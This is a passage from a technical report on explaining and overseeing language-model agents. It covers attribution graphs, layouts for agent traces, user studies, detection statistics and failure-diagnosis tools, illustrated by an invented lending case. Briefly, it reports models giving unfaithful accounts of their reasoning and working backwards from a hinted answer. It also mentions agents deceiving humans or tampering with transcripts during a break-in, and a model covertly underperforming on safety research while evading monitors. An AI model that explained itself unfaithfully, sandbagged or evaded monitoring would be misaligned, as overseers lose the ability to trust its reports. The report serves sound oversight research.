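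Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic compared a language model's explanation of its answer with measurements taken inside the model. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the sum 36 + 59, which it answered correctly, and asked how it had worked it out. It described the school method of adding the last digits and carrying the one. Barez and colleagues recount that the measurements showed the model had instead combined memorised patterns with a rough estimate of the total.

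Explanations of long agent runs have a further weakness, because the model has to reconstruct many steps from the trace. Vineis and colleagues had a person reconstruct what one type of agent had done at each step and compared this with two automatic reports. A report that a language model wrote from a single prompt matched the person's reconstruction on 7.5% of the points. A report built step by step, with checks against the trace, matched it on 90.4%. The gap is very large, although the comparison used only about a dozen runs and counted any discrepancy on a point as an error.

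An officer who doubts the agent's explanation can test it by changing the input. For example, if the agent claims that it checked the pay period, a developer could change "fortnight" to "month" in the payslip text and rerun the step several times. If the model returns 1,500 for both versions, the pay period made no difference to the result, even if the agent wrote that it checked it. The test takes a few minutes and doesn't require access to the model's internals.

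### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph is a diagram of the activity inside a model that contributed to one answer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic describe how to build one in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). The basic unit is a feature, a pattern of activity that people can often match to a recognisable concept, such as "a number ending in 6". The method has six steps:

1. Train a readable substitute. Some layers of a language model move information between tokens, and others process the information at each token. Researchers train a second network, called a transcoder, to imitate the processing layers while using only a few active features at a time.
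2. Run one prompt through the substitute and record which features are active. The imitation is imperfect, so the software adds an error term wherever it differs from the original. With these terms, the result matches the original model on that prompt.
3. Calculate how much each feature influenced the next ones. The software holds the movement of information between tokens fixed, which reduces the influence of one feature on another to a multiplication: the strength of the first feature times the weight of the connection. In a made-up example, a feature with strength 4 and a connection of weight 0.5 contributes 2.
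4. Prune the graph by removing features that contributed little to the answer.
5. Draw what is left. Researchers look at the texts that activate each feature most strongly, give it a name and group similar features together.
6. Test the graph on the original model, by suppressing or replacing a feature and checking whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

For 36 + 59, a simplified version of the graph looks like this:

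```
"about 36"  ──┐
              ├──> "sum is about 92" ──┐
"about 60"  ──┘                        │

├──> 95
"ends in 6" ──┐                        │
              ├──> "sum ends in 5"  ───┘
"ends in 9" ──┘
```

The upper path estimates the size of the total, and the lower path gets the last digit from a memorised pattern. Together they leave only 95, because the nearest other numbers ending in 5, 85 and 105, are too far from the estimate. Nothing in the graph corresponds to carrying the one.

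Another example from the same group shows the last step of the method. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered Austin, and the graph led from Dallas through features for Texas to Austin. The researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, and the model answered Sacramento. This change in the answer is much stronger evidence than the graph alone, because it shows that the features affect the answer.

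Graphs can also reveal reasoning that starts from the answer. In a case that Barez and colleagues describe, Claude 3.5 Haiku received a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. Its written steps looked like an ordinary calculation that gave a cosine as 0.8 and arrived at 4. The graph showed that the model had worked backwards from the hint to find an intermediate value that would produce 4.

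### What the graphs leave out

An attribution graph covers only part of the model's computation, and no fixed percentage describes how much. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that the method captured only a fraction even for short, simple prompts. The error terms stand for activity that nobody has explained. Because the method holds the movement of information between tokens fixed, the graph also can't show why the model attended to one word instead of another. This is a serious gap in the payslip case, where the question is why "fortnight" had no effect. Pruning removes more of the computation from the graph. A name like "about 36" is a researcher's interpretation of examples.

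Graphs also take a lot of expert time. Anthropic reported that understanding one took a few hours, even for prompts of tens of words, and that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it tried. At three hours each, graphs for the 120 misread payslips would take 360 hours, and the agent's instructions and payslip text would be far longer than Anthropic's prompts. A provider might reasonably build a graph for a single case after a developer had narrowed the fault to the model. Anthropic has released software that builds graphs for some small downloadable models, but a lender can't use it on a hosted model.

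This had not changed much by late 2026. Jia and Mu still describe the method as labour-intensive and limited to individual examples, and Barez and colleagues note that detailed methods scale poorly, while less demanding ones give only coarse results or correlations. One less demanding method is the probe, a small classifier trained to predict something from a model's internal activity. Jia and Mu trained one to predict whether the model would ignore a planted error, correct it or follow it. The probe seemed to be 99.9% accurate, but its accuracy fell to 75% when they replaced the crude labels it had learned from.

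They then tried to change the model's behaviour by shifting its activity along the directions the probe used. Shifting it along a single direction had no effect, but shifting it along eight together changed the model's behaviour in about a quarter of the cases where it had followed the error. A probe can therefore predict what a model will do even if it doesn't measure the cause, so a display should not present the probe's output as the reason for the model's answer.

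*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) tries to automate more of the comparison with written reasoning by translating the activity in each layer into representative words and following how they change as the model writes. It reports that faithful and unfaithful reasoning differ in how meaning moves through the layers, and that no single layer is enough to tell them apart. Gao and colleagues instead trained models with far fewer connections, which makes the paths through them easier to find. According to Barez and colleagues, such models perform worse than ordinary ones of the same size, and matching ordinary performance would require impractically large models.

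### Labels for a display

A loan officer has no time to work out which of these kinds of evidence a sentence on the screen belongs to. Each line should therefore carry a label: observed, stated by the model, or inferred. For the invented case, with invented test results, the display might look like this:

| Label | Line on the screen | Origin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Observed | The payslip reader returned "Pay period: fortnight. Pay: 1,500.00 EUR" | `read_payslip` span |
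| Observed | The model returned a monthly income of 1,500 | `chat` span |
| Stated by the model | Before the answer: "The payslip shows pay of 1,500 euros" | Provider's summary of the reasoning |
| Stated by the model | Afterwards: "I confirmed that the income was monthly" | Reply to the officer, two days later |
| Observed | With "fortnight" changed to "month", the model returned 1,500 in ten out of ten runs | Developer's test |
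| Inferred | The model ignored the pay period | Developer, from the payslip and the test |

The display should keep the quotation marks around the model's statements and never shorten "I confirmed that the income was monthly" to "income confirmed". It should also distinguish reasoning that came before the answer from an explanation requested later, and show whether the reasoning is raw or summarised. If the provider withheld the reasoning, the display should show "withheld by the provider" rather than a blank.

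Each inference should be recorded with its author and links to the lines that support it, so that a reader who disagrees can check them. In an attribution graph, the strength of a feature and the effect of suppressing it should be labelled as observed, and its name and group as inferred.

Vineis and colleagues enforce part of this in software. Their method accepts a claim about an agent's run only if it points to a specific item in the trace, and leaves the question undecided if no such item exists. A pointer alone would not catch the misread payslip, because a claim that the monthly income is 1,500 euros could point to a payslip that does contain the number 1,500. The lender would also need the method's optional check that the cited text supports the claim. If this check ruled out the payslip, only the agent's own figure would support the claim. Vineis and colleagues call such a claim "self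 grounded" and count it among the cases where behaviour and evidence agree, but a lender should mark it as unverified.

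## Laying out an agent's steps so that people notice errors

A label on each line helps only the readers who reach that line. Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026), in *HANSEL*, examined 96 runs of agents that browse the web to answer questions. An average run had 12 steps, and only about three contained anything a person would need in order to check the answer. The rest were page loads, scrolling, abandoned searches and failed clicks. Few people read all of this. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews with 17 developers who described their oversight as spot checks and rules of thumb. The layout of a trace therefore strongly influences which errors people notice.

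### Six layouts for one task

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system whose agent works in a web browser, how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets for four visits. The family had two adults and two children, aged five and two. The agent often failed to find the youth price and estimated it instead. It also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, although state residents can get different prices. Neither the estimate nor the assumption produces an error message.

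| Layout | What the reader sees | Errors it exposes | Errors it hides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full chronological list | Every action in order, with the agent's comments and screenshots | Almost anything in the trace, for a reader who reaches it | The estimated price, which is one line among many |
| Collapsible summary | Headings such as "Find ticket prices", which open to show the steps | A missing or pointless stage | Errors under a heading that sounds fine |
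| Flowchart | Boxes for the main actions, with arrows for their order | A skipped stage, such as never opening the aquarium's own site | An estimate inside a box called "Get prices" |
| Branching graph | A flowchart that forks where the agent tried several routes | Failed actions, loops and abandoned routes | Steps that ran normally but gave a wrong value |
| Answer with citations | A short answer, with links to the pages behind its claims | A claim that its source does not support | Anything the agent never looked up, such as the resident price |
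| Checklist | Requirements for the answer and assumptions behind it, each linked to evidence | The estimate and the residency assumption, if the list includes them | Assumptions that nobody listed |

Magentic-UI's own display combines the first two layouts. *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes VibeTrace, a branching graph of a coding agent's actions. Each action is a node, which is larger if the action took longer and red if it failed. Users can restart a run from any node with a correction.

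Graphs can show more than the order of events. *TraceView* (Sajadi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) splits each step of a bug-fixing agent into a thought, an action and a result, and lets users label the links between them. If the agent draws the wrong conclusion from a failed test, a user can label the link from that result to the next thought "misinterpretation". The label is easy to see, but somebody has to find the misinterpretation before they can label it. Sajadi and colleagues mention an earlier project that labelled 14,000 pairs of elements from 120 runs, where the first round of labelling took months. The method suits researchers who study how agents go wrong better than it suits a person who wants to check one answer.

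### What people missed in the full trace

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company who had experience with agents. In the first, participants ran three tasks at once in Magentic-UI and could step in at any time. The table excludes attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems.

| Task | Wrong at the end | Typical error |
| --- | --- | --- |
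| Put a particular pizza in an online basket | 1 of 9 | The log listed three added items, but the basket had two |
| Save every tuna appetiser from a recipe site to a file | 5 of 10 | The agent did not scroll to a section whose heading was visible |
| Work out the saving on aquarium passes | 10 of 12 | The agent estimated the youth price |

Only one of the ten recipe files was strictly correct, but the researchers also accepted some reasonable alternatives. The agent estimated the youth price in six of the aquarium runs. Three of those six participants noticed, but none of the three reached the correct answer. Two people noticed the residency assumption, one because Magentic-UI prompted them about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

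These numbers measure task outcomes, so they combine the agent's mistakes with people's failure to spot or repair them. Some participants also saw an error and chose not to fix it. One got five of six recipes and decided this was "probably good enough".

### Flowchart, citations and checklist

The second study covered only checking. Participants, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, received finished runs and judged whether the answer was correct. They saw three tasks with each of three handmade displays, and two of the three answers were wrong. They could always consult the original trace as well.

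| | Flowchart | Citations | Checklist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct judgements of wrong answers | 39% | 52% | 65% |
| Correct judgements of right answers | 92% | 83% | 100% |
| Average time per task | 390 seconds | 390 seconds | 525 seconds |

Each display had its own tasks, so the checklist may look best only because its wrong answers were easier to catch. The percentages in the first row correspond to 9, 12 and 15 out of 23 judgements. Even if all 23 judgements were independent, the 95% intervals for the flowchart (about 22% to 59%) and the checklist (about 45% to 81%) would overlap. People also spent longest on the checklist. After the sessions but before the analysis, the researchers decided that "insufficient information" also counted as a correct response for some tasks.

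Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". A flowchart shows little except the process, and an agent can follow a sensible plan while getting one step badly wrong. However, some participants found the checklist confusing because it separated the evidence from the order of events. Participants went back to the original trace eight times with the checklist, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations.

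### The checklist linked to the trace

In their third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues put the checklist and the full trace on one screen. Clicking a requirement scrolled the trace to the relevant passage and screenshot. A green tick meant that the agent had met the requirement, a yellow question mark that this was unclear, and a red cross that the evidence contradicted the requirement. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this design and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers in each set were wrong. The researchers also balanced the tasks between the two displays, which removed the main weakness of the second study.

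| | Ordinary trace | New design | Effect size | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time, all answers | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Time, when people caught a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence from 1 to 7, all answers | 4.2 | 4.6 | 0.56 | −1.19 to 2.51 |
| Confidence, when people missed a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

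The effect size is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. Four of the five intervals include zero, so even the faster error-finding could be due to chance. The interval for the rise in confidence among people who missed an error only just excludes zero, and this is one of several comparisons, so that result also needs a larger study.

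The accuracy figures amount to 35 correct judgements out of 48 with the ordinary trace and 37 with the new design. The averages in the paper's results imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. They also rejected two of the 24 right answers with the ordinary trace and none with the new design. The new design therefore improved accuracy by reducing false alarms, without helping people catch more errors.

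One possible reason is that participants could use a browser, and many redid the task themselves whichever display they had. Another is that the researchers ticked a requirement whenever the trace stated that the agent had met it, even if the statement was false. People can easily miss a false statement in the middle of a long trace, but showing it as a green tick at the bottom of the screen gives them a reason to stop checking.

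Zhang and colleagues got a similar result with a different design. Their system, HANSEL, uses a language model to pick out the pages that an answer depends on, and reopens them with the agent's searches and filters still in place. It misses about 14% of the pages that human annotators considered evidence. Fourteen people saw the agent's answers to eight tasks, either in HANSEL or with ordinary source links, and had to submit a correct answer to each task. When the agent was wrong, they submitted the correct answer 68% of the time with HANSEL and 61% without. Overall accuracy was 82% with HANSEL and 75% without, which is not a significant difference. With HANSEL, correct submissions took 130 seconds instead of 168, and average confidence was 6.1 out of 7 instead of 4.8. Confidence rose more clearly than accuracy in both studies, much as it did among the fraud reviewers who saw bar charts of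 a scoring model.

### Understanding a trace and judging a result

The VibeTrace results look far better. Yan and colleagues recruited 20 people who had used coding agents and gave them ten recorded runs, each with one multiple-choice question. Everyone saw five runs as a branching graph and five as the same agent's ordinary text log. With the graph, they answered 95% of the questions correctly and took 44 seconds per question, compared with 76% and 100 seconds with the log. Both differences are statistically significant.

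*AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller study of the same kind. Eight people looked up facts about an agent's run, such as where the time went or which files it produced. With the new interface they answered 93% of questions correctly, at 90 seconds per question, compared with 80% at 145 seconds with an existing one. The quiz included guidance on where to find the information.

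Answering a question about a trace is a different task from judging whether a result is correct. A question like "Which step caused the failure?" reveals that something went wrong, and multiple-choice options include the right answer. Someone checking an ordinary result has neither clue and must first suspect a step, even if nothing in the trace looks suspicious.

In the invented lending case, a question might be "What income did the agent pass to the scoring tool?" Anyone could find the answer, 1,500 euros, in any of the six layouts. They could understand the trace fully and still accept the refusal. VibeTrace's red nodes would not help either, because every step finished without an error.

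The graph is more useful once somebody knows about a failure. Yan and colleagues describe a user who found three red nodes in a run that had failed to produce a web page. The first was a temporary limit on web searches and did no harm. The other two occurred because the agent had no permission to write files. A developer investigating a complaint has the same kind of task, so the VibeTrace study is good evidence for giving developers a branching graph, but weak evidence for giving one to loan officers, who don't know which refusals are wrong.

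### Explanations of known failures

In *XAI for Coding Agent Failures*, Joshi (2026) also tested people on runs they knew had failed. The 20 participants were ten software developers and ten people in roles such as design and product management. Each saw three failures: one as a raw trace, one as a raw trace plus an explanation from a chatbot of their choice, and one in Joshi's format, which combines a flow diagram, a written explanation and suggested fixes.

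| | Raw trace | With chatbot explanation | Joshi's format |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Root cause accuracy, developers | 42% | 68% | 89% |
| Root cause accuracy, others | 18% | 52% | 76% |
| Time to understand, developers | 8.4 minutes | 5.2 minutes | 3.0 minutes |
| Confidence from 1 to 7, developers | 3.2 | 4.8 | 6.1 |

These are large differences, but the format states the root cause and the fix, so participants could score well by repeating what they had read. The study would have been much more useful if it had included explanations that were wrong. Joshi's software assigned 26 of 32 failures to the correct category, so it would have misled people about the other six. He doesn't report how participants fared in such cases. Eighteen of the 20 praised the diagram, but no group saw the explanation without it, so we can't tell how much the diagram contributed.

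The only evidence for TraceView is the opinions of five researchers who tried it. Most rated it highly for making runs easier to scan than raw logs. When Sajadi and colleagues asked whether the graph could be read without guessing, the ratings ranged from 1 to 5. The participants wanted short summaries on the nodes, which had names like "T0" and "A0".

That complaint may explain why graphs help in some studies and not in others. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), 125 people checked a language model's solutions to school mathematics problems. Many of the solutions contained a planted error, and participants had to find the faulty step, so this task did require them to judge correctness. The graph was the best of the four formats. Participants were right 85.6% of the time with the graph and 73.5%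 with plain text, and the graph made them slightly faster.

The nodes in that graph contained the numbers, and the original problem was shown beside them, so the error was on the screen. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' flowchart, the nodes named actions, and the details were in screenshots behind them. A graph probably helps people catch errors when its boxes contain the values that could be wrong. At the invented lender, a reviewer could see the fault in a box that reads "Payslip: 1,500 per fortnight → monthly income: 1,500", but not in one that reads "Read payslip".

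### A checklist for the lending case

A checklist for the invented refusal could look like this:

```
REFUSED   score 24.7, approval requires 30

Assumptions
  CONTRADICTED   Income is monthly
                 payslip.pdf: "Pay period: fortnight"
  NOT CHECKED    The applicant has no other income
                 no document found
  NOT CHECKED    The loan statement covers all debts
                 no other source consulted

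Requirements
  MET            Income comes from the applicant's payslip
                 payslip.pdf: "Pay: 1,500.00 EUR"
  MET            Repayments come from a loan statement
                 "Monthly instalment: 650.00 EUR"
  MET            The score follows the lender's formula
                 recalculated: 60 - 43.3 + 8 = 24.7
```

The agent met all three requirements, but its decision was still wrong. A list of only those requirements would have reassured the officer, so the layout puts the assumptions first.

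The lender, rather than the agent, should write the list of assumptions, using the definitions of its own fields. An agent that overlooked the word "fortnight" would not detect that it had made an assumption, so it would leave out the line that could reveal the error. The scoring tool takes income per month, repayments per month and years in the current job, so every application would show a line for each of these definitions.

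The status of each line also needs care. Vineis and colleagues split a user's request into requirements that a person could check individually. For each requirement, they record whether the agent treated it as settled, which they infer from its next action, and separately whether the trace contains evidence for it. The invented agent treated the monthly income as settled when it passed 1,500 euros to the scoring tool, but that alone should never make the screen show "met". Unless ordinary code or a second model has compared the figure with the payslip, the line should read "not checked", with the payslip text below for the officer to read.

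People can stop reading even a good checklist. An officer who sees "Income is monthly: met" on 94 of every 100 applications will soon skip that line. The software could collapse the lines that the documents confirm and leave only the contradicted and unchecked ones open.

### Testing a display with planted faults

None of these studies involved loan officers, and a lender cannot assume that their results carry over. It can run its own test by planting faults in recorded cases:

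1. Start with cases that staff have confirmed as correct, and plant a fault in some of the copies. Carry the fault through to the result. If the income changes but the debt ratio stays the same, people will spot the broken arithmetic instead of the fault.
2. Include faults for which the checklist has no line, such as a payslip that belongs to somebody else. Otherwise the test can only flatter the checklist.
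3. Mix in sound cases, and don't tell participants how many there are.
4. Show every case in every display, but to different people, so that no display gets the easy cases.
5. Ask whether the decision is correct, which step is wrong if it isn't, and how confident the person is. Record the time.
6. Count a hit when somebody rejects a faulty case and names the right step, and a false alarm when somebody rejects a sound one.

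An experiment with AI checkers shows why a test of error-spotting needs correct cases as well as faulty ones. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models accept or reject restaurant recommendations, each accompanied by a short account, a long account or no account of how an assistant had checked it. The models rejected at least 99% of the wrong recommendations in all three conditions. But the most susceptible model also rejected correct recommendations, and the rate of these false alarms rose from 58% with no account to 96% with the long one. In two other models, the rate barely changed. All five would have scored nearly perfectly on a test with only wrong recommendations. The numbers may be very different for people, but a test of people without correct cases would also miss false alarms.

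Chen and colleagues also found that the models raised fewer false alarms when each piece of evidence included the name of the restaurant it described. A lender with joint applicants could easily label each payslip quotation with the applicant's name.

Two formulas separate how well people tell faulty cases from sound ones and how readily they reject. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives them for people who check AI-assisted work:

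```
d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c  = −1/2 × [ z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate) ]
```

The function z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. A higher d' means people tell the cases apart better. A lower c means they reject more readily, whether or not there is a fault. Rates of 0% and 100% would give infinite values, so the usual correction adds half a case to the count and one to the total. An officer who caught five faults out of five would get 5.5 / 6, or 92%.

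Suppose 12 officers at the invented lender each judge 30 cases, ten in each of three displays, and half the cases in each display contain a planted fault. That gives 60 judgements of faulty cases and 60 of sound ones per display.

| Invented test | Chronological list | Checklist without source text | Checklist with source text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hits | 36 of 60 (60%) | 48 of 60 (80%) | 48 of 60 (80%) |
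| False alarms | 6 of 60 (10%) | 18 of 60 (30%) | 6 of 60 (10%) |
| Accuracy | 75% | 75% | 85% |
| d' | 1.53 | 1.37 | 2.12 |
| c | 0.51 | −0.16 | 0.22 |
| Average time | 150 seconds | 95 seconds | 110 seconds |
| Confidence after missing a fault | 3.9 | 5.2 | 4.4 |

The checklist without source text made officers more likely to reject, but no better at telling faulty cases from sound ones. Their accuracy did not change, so an evaluation that measured only accuracy would have found no effect. The share of faults they caught rose from 60% to 80%, which would have looked like a success in a test where every case contained a fault. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that evaluations based on accuracy and on agreement with the AI miss this kind of shift. Officers who missed a fault were also most confident with this display, and so least likely to ask a colleague.

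A shift towards rejection can still be worthwhile. At the rates in the table, officers with the chronological list would catch 72 of the 120 misread applications in the invented log and raise 188 false alarms among the other 1,880. With the first checklist they would catch 96 and raise 564. The 24 extra catches would require 376 more needless reviews, or about 16 per catch. At five minutes each, those reviews would take about 31 hours, which many lenders would accept to spare applicants a wrongful refusal. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives a general formula for the best threshold, which depends on the share of faulty cases and on how good or bad each outcome is.

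The checklist with source text would catch the same 96 with only 188 false alarms, so the lender would prefer it if the result held up. But the test is too small to be sure. The difference in d' between this checklist and the chronological list is 0.59, with a 95% interval from about −0.2 to 1.4. For the same difference, the lender would need nearly twice as many judgements for the interval to exclude zero, and more if errors by the same officer tend to be correlated.

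The hit rates are probably too high as well. Half the test cases were faulty, compared with 6% of the real applications, and people who keep finding faults tend to look harder for the next one. The lender could check this by mixing a few planted cases into the officers' ordinary work, with the software blocking any decision on them from reaching an applicant.

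## Searching large numbers of logs for faults

An operator at the invented lender who suspects that something is wrong, without knowing what, can start by reading logs at random. If a share p of the cases is faulty and the operator reads n of them, the chance of having at least one faulty case in the pile is

```
1 − (1 − p)^n
```

If 6% of applications have a misread payslip, 50 logs will include at least one of them a little over 95% of the time. The operator still has to notice it, and people who used Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' flowchart recognised only 39% of wrong answers. If the operator notices 40% of the faults they see, p in the formula becomes 0.4p, and the chance of finding at least one in 50 logs falls to 70%. The operator would have to read 124 logs to bring it back to 95%.

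Reading a random sample becomes impractical when faults are rare. If one case in a thousand is faulty, a reader needs 2,995 logs for a 95% chance of catching at least one fault, or 7,488 if they notice only 40% of faults. The formula assumes that the sample is a small fraction of all the logs. If two of the lender's 2,000 logs were faulty, a reader who recognised every fault would need to read 1,553 for the same chance of catching at least one. Someone who has read n logs and found no faults can be 95% confident that the fault rate is below about 3/n. Finding none in 50 logs is therefore compatible with a fault rate of almost 6%, even if the reader would have recognised every fault.

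### Choosing which logs to read

A random sample lets the lender estimate how common a fault is, but it can easily miss a small group of cases. For a stratified sample, the lender divides the logs into groups and takes some from each. Suppose the payslips come in 25 layouts, and the rarest accounts for 20 of the 2,000 applications. A random sample of 50 logs would miss that layout about 60% of the time. Taking two logs from each layout also gives a sample of 50, but always includes the rarest layout.

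The lender then has to weight the results by each layout's share of applications. If both logs from the rare layout are faulty and the other 48 are sound, 4% of the sample is faulty, but the estimate for all applications is 1%, because only 1% use that layout. The groups also need to be related to the fault. Stratifying by branch would do little to expose a misreading that depends on how often people are paid.

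Reading complaints is usually the quickest way to find faults. Suppose 15 refused applicants complain, and the system misread fortnightly payslips in six of their cases. Reading five of the 15 files would give a 96% chance of finding at least one misread payslip, about the same as reading 50 random logs. But the complaints cannot be used to estimate how common the fault is, and they do not reveal loans that were wrongly approved, because nobody complains about those. It makes sense to read the complaints first, and then a random sample to look for faults that nobody has complained about.

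### Rules, clusters and language models

People can read only a small part of a large log. Huo and colleagues note that the record of one long agent task can exceed 100,000 tokens, most of them irrelevant to any given failure. Software can read the whole log in one of three main ways.

A fixed rule searches logs for a pattern that somebody has defined in advance. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (Shu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) applied such rules to 2,500 runs by coding agents. The paper's software classifies every step as one of nine types of action, such as reading a file, searching or running a command. It also labels the outcome of each action, such as whether an edit survived to the end or the agent later overwrote it. The rules then detect named patterns, such as a loop of repeated searches or a skipped check.

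Search loops were the most stable sign of a difficult task. The choice of files was too coarse a measure to separate failed runs from successful ones, but the choice of function within a file was more informative. Shu and colleagues offer these patterns as clues for deciding which runs to review, and say they do not establish the root cause of an individual failure. The patterns can also show wasted work in successful runs. In one pair of runs that solved the same task, one agent took 10 steps with no failed actions, and the other took 49 with repeated failures.

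The invented lender defines its income field as "per month", so even before anyone suspected the pay period, it could write a rule to flag every payslip whose text does not contain the word "month". The rule would find all 120 misread applications in seconds, along with any monthly payslips that print only a range of dates.

Clustering groups similar logs without needing a rule. Software turns each log into a list of numbers, so that similar logs get similar numbers, and uses those numbers to form the groups. A person then reads a few logs from each group. The result depends heavily on what the software compares. If it compared the agent's steps, the lender's applications would probably fall into one large group, because the agent takes the same four steps whether or not it misreads the payslip. If it compared the payslip texts, the fortnightly ones might form their own group, or they might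 be scattered among groups that reflect employers and layouts.

Language models can search for things that are hard to express as a rule. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) used them to study the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, in which hundreds of OpenAI agents took part. The investigators ran twelve searches over about 1,300 transcripts, each for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or tampering with transcripts. A model went through every part of every transcript, listed the entries that showed the behaviour, explained each one and rated its importance from 1 to 5. Each finding points to a particular entry, so a person can open it and check the finding.

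### When most flags are wrong

Suppose 1% of 10,000 logs are faulty, and a detector catches 80% of the faulty ones and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones.

| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 80 | 495 | 575 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,405 | 9,425 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 80 of the 575 flags are right, or about 14%. The detector is not especially bad. There are simply 99 times as many sound logs as faulty ones, so even a small error rate among them produces most of the flags. The general formula is

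```
                        p × hit rate
share right  =  ────────────────────────────────────────────
                p × hit rate + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate
```

At the invented lender, where 6% of applications are misread, the same detector would flag 96 misread applications and 94 sound ones, so about half its flags would be right. When faults are rare, reducing false alarms raises the share of correct flags far more than catching more faults does. In the table, catching all 100 faulty logs would raise that share only to 17%, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise it to 45%.

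A second detector with the same error rates could check the 575 flags. It would keep 64 of the faulty logs and about 25 of the sound ones, so 72% of the remaining flags would be correct, but it would miss another 16 faults. This works only if the two detectors make unrelated mistakes, and two prompts to the same language model probably lead to many of the same ones.

A detector can still be worth using when only 14% of the logs it flags contain a fault, because a reviewer reading logs at random would find a fault in only 1% of them. At five minutes per log, reading the 575 flagged logs takes 48 hours, while reading the whole set would take 833. It would be a mistake to let such a detector reverse decisions automatically or to report every flag as a fault.

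METR had this problem when it searched for agents that had considered alerting humans to the break-in. The search returned ten hits, and METR judged that three to six were real. A set of rules for finding another rare kind of message returned 351 entries, and METR expects most of them to be false positives.

Missed faults are harder to see because nobody opens the logs that the detector didn't flag. The 20 missed faults in the table are among 9,425 unflagged logs, so a reviewer would need to read about 1,400 of these at random for a 95% chance of finding at least one. The hit rate is therefore often a guess. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that its monitors mostly missed a model doing worse work on some safety research without saying so.

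### Tracing a failure to a step

When a run fails, people need to find where it went wrong. Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTRX*, define the critical step as the earliest failure from which the agent does not recover. This excludes mistakes that the agent later repairs, and the visible breakdown at the end if an earlier mistake made it unavoidable. The researchers annotated 170 failed runs by hand, which took 20 to 24 minutes per run and 62.5 hours in total.

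The AgentRx software writes constraints that a correct run should satisfy. It derives some from the tool descriptions and any written policy, and others from what has happened so far in the run. Each constraint has a condition that determines when it applies and a test that the step must pass. In one example, an agent looks up a product and reports 11 available T-shirt options, so AgentRx recounts the options in the tool's response and compares the two numbers. Ordinary code checks some constraints, and a language model checks those that need judgement. AgentRx lists the violations with their evidence, and another language model uses the list to choose the critical step and one of nine causes. That model may disregard a violation if the rest of the run suggests that it was harmless.

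For the invented refusal, a constraint might look like this:

```
applies when   the agent passes an income to score_application
test           income = pay on the payslip × paydays per year / 12
result         VIOLATED: 1,500 is not 1,500 × 26 / 12 = 3,250
evidence       payslip.pdf: "Pay period: fortnight"
```

Barke and colleagues report that AgentRx is better than earlier work at locating the critical step, with an average relative gain of 75%. On customer-service tasks, for example, accuracy more than doubled, from 18.8% to 42.7%, but most answers were still wrong. The table compares AgentRx with a language model that judged the same runs without the evidence AgentRx adds.

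| Failed runs | Median steps | Model alone | AgentRx |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customer service in a shop | 36 | 29.9% | 42.7% |
| Cloud-service incidents | 3 | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| Web and file tasks | 33 | 32.6% | 36.4% |
| Mixed tasks from two earlier collections | 10 | 51.9% | 61.5% |

The 82.5% is less impressive than it looks, because a random guess in a run of three steps would be right a third of the time. The AgentRx column also shows only the best of several configurations for each kind of run. For the cloud incidents, the best one used only a checklist of possible causes, and adding the constraint violations lowered accuracy to 80.2%. The violations clearly helped with the customer-service runs, where the tools were well defined and there was a written policy to check against. A lender's scoring process is more like those runs than like open-ended web tasks.

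Even genuine violations can mislead the search for a cause, because some are consequences of the failure. In one web task, an agent planned its next steps as though it had downloaded a PDF when it had not. AgentRx attributed the failure to a safety filter that blocked the agent at step 51, long after the real mistake.

The cheaper version of AgentRx costs about $0.18 per run, compared with $0.05 for the model alone, so the lender could process all 2,000 applications for about $360. But every run in the benchmark had failed, so the results don't show how often AgentRx would report a fault in a sound run. Until somebody measures that, AgentRx is better suited to diagnosing known failures than to finding unknown ones.

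*TRAIL* (2025) instead tests whether a model can find all the errors in a trace. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) describes TRAIL as containing 148 traces with 841 annotated errors, or nearly six per trace. Each annotation gives the error's location, category, evidence and impact. The benchmark scores location and category separately and jointly. The joint score is the relevant one when a flag is meant to tell a developer what to repair, because a model that finds the right span but labels a misread tool result as a planning mistake could send the developer to the wrong part of the system.

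### Causal error graphs

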